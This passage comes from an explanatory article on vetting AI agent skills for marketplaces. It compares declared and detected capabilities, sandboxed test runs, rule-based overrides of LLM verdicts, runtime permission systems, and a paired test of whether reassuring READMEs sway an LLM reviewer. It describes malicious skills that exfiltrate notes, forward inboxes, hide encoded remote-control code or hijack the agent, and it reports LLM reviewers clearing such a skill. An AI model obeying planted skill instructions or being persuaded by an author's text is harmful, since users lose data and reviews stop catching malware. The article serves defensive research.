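Wu and colleagues identify the capabilities a skill's author declares by using a program to read the structured fields and a language model to read the descriptions. They drop any capability that the model can't support with a passage quoted word for word from the skill, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. They also apply this check to capabilities that a model finds in the instructions. It removed 5.7% of the models' answers. The check stops a model from inventing a statement, but the model can still misread a real one.

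People can mostly agree on what a skill claims. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled the security-relevant behaviour declared in 920 SKILL.md files, without looking at the code. Working independently on the first 120 files, they chose exactly the same broad categories for 90% of them. The researchers didn't use a language model for this because it might infer capabilities that the skill's author never stated.

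The declared list in Unit 42's method contains only capabilities that the author says the skill has, so it leaves out denials such as "Works only on your computer." A note formatter that denies using the internet therefore looks the same as one that doesn't mention it. But a false denial is stronger evidence against the author than silence, so a review should list denials and promised safeguards as claims too.

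Some promised safeguards are hard to check because they are only instructions to the agent. *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that different agents, or the same agent on different runs, may interpret such an instruction differently. For example, a reviewer can confirm that SKILL.md instructs the agent to ask before deleting anything, but not that every agent will follow that instruction.

### Compare the two lists

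The comparison itself is simple:

```
found in the skill:    read files, write files, send web requests
declared by author:    read files, write files

found, not declared:   send web requests
declared, not found:   nothing
```

Undeclared capabilities are a more serious mismatch than permissions that a skill declares but never uses, which Unit 42 says are almost always harmless leftovers from a template.

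For note-formatter, a fuller comparison that includes denials would look like this:

| The author's words | Where | What the review finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reads the notes in the folder you choose" | SKILL.md | The script opens only that folder | Supported |
| "Leaves your original notes unchanged" | README | The script saves its changes in new files | Supported |
| "Works only on your computer" | README | Line 41 of the script sends a web request to an outside address | Contradicted |
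| "Sends an anonymous usage count" | Comment on line 40 | The request contains the full text of each note | Contradicted |
| "Checked by an independent security firm" | README | Nothing in the folder names the firm or links to a report | Unresolved |

The reviewer blocks this version because it sends private notes to an outside address and the author denies it. The reviewer doesn't need to decide whether the author meant to steal the notes. A careless developer might have added an online spelling check and forgotten to update the README, but users would lose their privacy either way.

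If the author then corrects the README to say that the skill sends notes to a spelling service, the contradiction is gone, but the reviewer would still find that notes leave the computer. The skill could be published with a warning that names the address where notes are sent, and users could decide whether to accept that.

### How common are mismatches?

A mismatch alone can't justify blocking a skill, because most skills have at least one. In early 2026, Wu and colleagues examined 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them, or 91% by a broader count. Nearly half of the 250,706 mismatches were declared capabilities that the skill didn't seem to use.

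He et al. found a much lower rate in a study of 4,556 skills with code, in which people reviewed every result. In 9.4% of the skills, the code did something security-relevant that the description didn't cover. In another 24.3%, the description was merely less detailed than the code. For example, a description might say that the skill produces a report but not name the output file.

The two studies used different skills, but their definitions probably explain much of the gap. He and colleagues counted the whole SKILL.md file as the description and accepted general wording. Wu and colleagues treated instructions in SKILL.md as behaviour, so a skill could openly tell the agent to run a program and still count as having an undeclared capability. For a marketplace, the more lenient definition seems better, since users can read the instructions as well as the metadata.

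The tool that He and colleagues built found 96.5% of the confirmed inconsistencies, and 84.8% of its flags were correct. It gives the language model the actual operation from the code rather than a label such as "reads a file", which would apply to reading either a private key or a list of recipes. In a test on 300 skills, removing this information lowered the detection rate from 94.7% to 79.0%.

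It is much harder to tell why a mismatch exists. Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent, but nobody checked these labels by hand. Some of the results follow from the classification rules. For example, they report that 96% of undeclared capabilities in the family of instructions to the agent were adversarial, but their first rule classifies every capability in that family as an attempt to hijack the agent.

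Another rule labels an undeclared capability as credential theft if the skill handles a credential and also connects to the internet. Many legitimate skills that log in to their own service would meet that condition, and the analysis doesn't record where the data goes. The method classed 8.8% of the skills as malicious, compared with the 1.9% that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed by hand on ClawHub. The mismatches are therefore useful for deciding what to examine, but the intent labels are weak evidence against a particular author.

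### Let only confirmed claims lower a finding

The note-formatter table marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) uses the same three categories to check how AI companion programs describe themselves. Before checking a claim, the auditor decides what evidence could establish it and where to find that evidence. For skills, the code can show which files a script opens, a test run can show what the script sends, and an outside record may show who owns the receiving address.

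If a reviewer can't confirm or refute an author's claim, the claim should not change the finding. This rule would have helped with the malicious setup skill from Trail of Bits, because nothing in the folder could confirm that the library server belonged to the company.

Under this rule, a reviewer can still approve an honest skill that does something odd. For example, a skill called leak-checker might read a user's saved passwords and contact an outside service, as a password-stealing skill would. According to its README, it sends only the first five characters of each password's digital fingerprint, and the service returns a list of leaked fingerprints that begin with the same characters. The skill then looks for a match on the user's computer.

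A reviewer can check each part of this explanation. The code cuts the fingerprint to five characters, a test run with fake passwords shows that nothing else leaves the computer, and the service's website describes the same procedure and address. The reviewer can then downgrade the finding from suspected theft to a warning that the skill reads passwords. If the README had only called the skill a trusted security tool, the reviewer would have had nothing to confirm, and the finding would have remained suspected theft.

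The system closest to this step is *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for small models that an organisation can run itself. Ordinary programs first collect suspicious behaviour from the whole skill. One model role, the intent analyst, reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities the skill's purpose would require. Another, the risk adjudicator, judges whether each behaviour is necessary for that purpose and looks for evidence that it is harmless. For the most serious risks, such as taking control of the agent, the evidence must address that specific risk.

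The researchers compared SKILLLITE with the same small model (Google's Gemma 4) reviewing each skill in a single step:

| Test set | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate, SKILLLITE | False positive rate, model alone | False positive rate, SKILLLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench, 7,944 skills | 47.4% | 86.9% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| SkillTrustBench, 4,506 skills | 64.0% | 96.1% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
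| Skills from public sites, 456, including 157 confirmed malicious | 3.8% | 73.7% | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Removing the intent analyst cut the detection rate on SkillTrustBench from 96.1% to 29.2%. A small model apparently needs a description of a skill's purpose before it can detect behaviour that doesn't fit that purpose.

But the author writes the skill's stated purpose. Ou and colleagues report that most of SKILLLITE's errors on the real skills were misses, in which the suspicious behaviour could seem consistent with the declared function. A malicious author should therefore have a better chance of getting a skill past review if its stated purpose fits the harmful behaviour. The researchers didn't test this by keeping the skills the same and changing only their descriptions.

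The two roles are also not fully separate. In the printed prompts, the risk adjudicator receives the full SKILL.md as well as the intent analyst's summary, so the author's arguments still reach the model that gives the verdict. The study doesn't include a version in which the adjudicator sees only the summary and the evidence.

A review can apply the same rule to the reviewer's reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that checks whether each claim in a model's security analysis rests on evidence in the code or on an outside assumption. If an LLM reviewer clears the setup skill because "the address belongs to the company", such a check should reject that reason.

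### Run the skill where reading isn't enough

A test run can show what a skill does without relying on anyone's description of it. Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, had a language model look for the risky parts of each skill and write ordinary-looking tasks that would trigger them. An agent then performed those tasks in a sealed environment stocked with suitable files and fake passwords, and a model judged the record of what happened. It chose one of four verdicts:

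- The agent completed the task and nothing harmful happened.
- The agent noticed something harmful and refused to do it.
- The agent did something harmful.
- The record was too incomplete to tell.

The first verdict counts as harmless and the next two as malicious. On 100 skills, half of them malicious, the method caught 88% of the malicious skills and flagged 8% of the harmless ones. The best scanner that only read the files caught 70% and flagged 12%. A version of that scanner with a language model caught 98% but flagged 90% of the harmless skills.

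Lan and Xiao also had an attacker repeatedly rewrite 20 malicious skills to look more innocent. Within two rounds, two scanners that read the files went from catching all 20 to catching none, while the test runs kept catching 19 or 20. However, the attacker chose the rewrites that best fooled the file scanners, so an attacker who prepared for test runs might do better against them.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much test runs improve the detection of malicious skills compared with reading alone. They used F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. A model scored 0.70 when it saw only the skill's content, 0.85 when it also saw evidence from a test run, and 0.89 when findings from fixed rules were added. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged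 5 of 60 harmless ones.

The test environment blocks dangerous actions and records whether the agent attempted or refused them. The system also separates what the agent reported from what the computer recorded. If an agent writes that it refused to send a password, this doesn't show that the skill contained an instruction to send one, so the reviewer has to find that instruction in the skill's files.

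A clean run is only weak evidence that a skill is harmless. Note-formatter might send notes only on its tenth use, or only when a file contains the word "bank". *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore counts a run as inconclusive if the agent refuses, runs out of time or never reaches the suspicious part. An inconclusive run should leave the finding unchanged.

Marketplaces also have to choose which skills to test by running them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that earlier studies of agent skills ran only those that a first check had selected. If an innocent explanation keeps a skill from being selected, the skill is never run. Running a random sample as well would catch some of these cases.

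### Keep findings that no model can cancel

In Unit 42's method, a language model judges each skill using the list of mismatches and the skill's own files. A separate rule then rates the risk based on the list. If the rating is high or critical, the skill counts as malicious regardless of the model's verdict. Certain combinations in the code are always critical, such as downloading a program and running it, or encoding data and sending it.

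Wu and colleagues describe a real malicious skill for editing presentations, in which one line of a long script hid a program that repeatedly tried to give an outsider control of the computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had the list and the files, but both judged the skill safe. Sonnet wrote that running and decoding hidden code was "necessary for its core functionality". The rule overrode their verdicts because it had detected encoded code that the script decoded and ran.

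The researchers tested the whole method on 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills. For comparison, the same model, Opus 4.6, reviewed each skill in a single call without the list or the rule:

| Malicious skills | Detected by Unit 42's method | Detected by a single call |
|---|---|---|
| 44 real ones | 28 (64%) | 14 (32%) |
| 160 generated with the Skill-Inject method | 155 (97%) | 138 (86%) |
| 200 generated with the SkillJect method | 192 (96%) | 126 (63%) |
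| All 404 | 375 (93%) | 278 (69%) |

The method wrongly flagged 11 of the harmless skills (2.2%), compared with 3 (0.6%) for the single call.

The overall detection rate of 93% is too optimistic as a guide to real attacks, because the researchers generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves. The method caught 28 of the 44 real ones. With so small a sample, the true detection rate for similar malware could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 76%. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the method caught 38, so the choice of model may also matter a great deal.

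The study also doesn't show how much the rule contributed by itself, since the single call lacked both the rule and the list. Some of the extra detections may have come from the list, which gave the model better evidence.

An author can still influence the rule. Apart from the combinations that are always critical, much of the risk rating depends on which capabilities are undeclared, and a language model helps decide what the author has declared. Declaring a capability can therefore lower the rating. The rule is also weaker for skills without code, because a rating based only on instructions can't go above medium unless there are at least two warning signs. Unit 42 acknowledges that someone who has read the paper could write descriptions that confuse the model.

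Rules that a model can't override will also flag some legitimate skills. This rule would probably flag leak-checker, which encodes passwords and then sends part of the result. A person should be able to clear such a skill after seeing the test results, and Wu and colleagues recommend an appeal process for this reason. That person would need to judge the evidence rather than the author's reply, or the author could use the appeal to try to persuade them too.

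### Enforce the limits when the skill runs

Some claims are easier to enforce than to verify. If the author says that note-formatter runs entirely on the user's computer, the agent can block the skill's internet access. The skill will still work normally if the claim is true, and the notes will stay on the computer if it is false, even if the reviewer missed the skill's web request.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a system modelled on the permissions that Android apps request. Each skill comes with a list of permissions, such as reading files or sending data to a website. Before the agent performs an action, SkillGuard checks whether the list allows it. If the action runs a script, another model first identifies which permissions the script needs.

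The researchers tested it on 50 skills, each with two malicious versions. One version disguised the harmful instruction as part of the normal work, and the other stated it bluntly. The table combines the two, while task completion comes from the disguised version only:

| Agent and model | Successful attacks, without SkillGuard | Successful attacks, with SkillGuard | Tasks completed, without SkillGuard | Tasks completed, with SkillGuard |
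|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 36 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |

Across the three agents, the success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for disguised attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for blunt ones. SkillGuard also used about 25% more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

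Pan and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the protection, because the test automatically approved every declared permission, including any that a user might have refused. But the test also favored the defense in one way, because the researchers wrote the permission lists themselves, based on the clean versions of the skills. On a marketplace, a malicious skill's author would write the list and could request internet access. A reviewer could still see that request and ask why, for example, a note formatter needs it.

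Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. One malicious email skill forwarded the whole inbox to an outsider, which takes the same permissions as sending an ordinary message. Limiting a skill to particular addresses would stop some of these attacks. *SkillScope* (2026) goes further and allows an action only if the user's current task requires it, so a skill asked to send one message couldn't also forward the inbox.

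The limits have to be outside the skill's text, because agents often don't check that text before acting on it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 open-source agents and confirmed 104 ways in which a skill's text could cause a harmful operation. Only 33 still worked when the researchers gave the agent the same text as an ordinary request. OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs supplied with an installed skill.

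The limits also have to belong to the version the marketplace reviewed. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loader that can enforce this. Before the agent reads a skill, the loader compares it with the record of the approved version and applies that version's permissions. Looking up the record took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on where it was stored. The loader can't check text that a skill later fetches from the internet, so network access still needs a limit.

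### Where a model still reads the author's text

All four of the main systems still expose a language model to the author's words:

| System | Where a model reads the author's text |
|---|---|
| Unit 42's method (Wu and colleagues) | When extracting claims, when extracting behaviour from instructions, and in the final judgment |
| SKILLLITE (Ou and colleagues) | When inferring the skill's purpose and when judging the risk |
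| Runtime Skill Audit (Lan and Xiao) | When planning the tests, when running the skill, and in the record used for the verdict |
| SkillGuard (Pan and colleagues) | When running the skill and when working out which permissions a script needs |

An operator could remove some of these ways to sway a reviewer, for instance by giving the final judge only the checked claims and the recorded behaviour. But a model will still have to read the instructions in SKILL.md, so the operator also needs to measure how easily its own reviewer is swayed.

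### Test the reviewer with paired skills

Suppose an operator has 200 skills that it knows to be malicious. It makes two copies of each, one with a neutral README and one with a reassuring README of about the same length. The scripts and SKILL.md stay the same. The reviewer then judges all 400 copies separately:

| | Flagged with reassuring README | Passed with reassuring README | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
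| Flagged with neutral README | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Passed with neutral README | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The detection rate falls from 80% to 70%. To see whether this could be chance, the operator can use McNemar's exact test, which considers only the 40 skills whose verdict changed. If the README made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. The test calculates how often 40 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10:

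```
p = 2 × P(10 or fewer heads in 40 tosses)
  = 2 × 0.0011
  = about 0.002
```

Chance alone would produce such a split only about twice in a thousand tests, so the README probably lowered the detection rate. The size of the drop is less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 percentage points. If 12 verdicts had changed one way and 8 the other, p would be about 0.5, and there would be very little evidence of an effect.

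Pairing makes the test more sensitive because each skill is compared with itself. If the operator treated the copies as two unrelated groups of 200, the same results would give a p-value of about 0.02. Wu and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare their method with the single call. The two methods disagreed about 109 skills, and Unit 42's was right about 99 of them.

A model can give different verdicts on identical text, so even with a low p-value, the README may not have caused all 30 lost detections. The operator can measure this variation by reviewing the neutral copies twice. If about ten verdicts change in each direction between those two runs, perhaps ten of the 30 lost detections were ordinary variation too.

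Reviewing each copy several times gives a clearer answer. With five reviews per copy, the operator can take the majority verdict for each copy and apply the same test to the 200 pairs. The operator shouldn't count five reviews of one skill as five skills, because that would make the result look far more certain than it is. For the same reason, near-identical skills from one attacker should count as one skill.

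The operator should also test skills that the reviewer missed with the neutral README. If it tested only the 160 that the reviewer had flagged, random changes in the verdicts could only turn flagged skills into missed ones, so even a meaningless README would seem to hide some attacks.

One README can't represent everything an author might write, so the operator should test the reviewer with READMEs that offer several kinds of reassurance. If the operator then changes the reviewer's instructions to fix a weakness, it should test the new instructions on skills it hasn't used before. It needs a separate test to measure what an attacker could achieve by revising the README after each rejection.

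The same test on 200 harmless skills shows whether the reassuring README makes the reviewer miss harm in particular or makes it more lenient in general. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 40 of them with the neutral README. If it still flags 40 with the reassuring one, it has become worse at telling malicious skills from harmless ones. If it flags only 20, it has become more lenient towards both.

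Even general leniency is a problem, because authors choose what they write. If attackers use the reassuring README while honest authors keep writing ordinary ones, the operator gets the lower detection rate (70%) and the higher false positive rate (20%).
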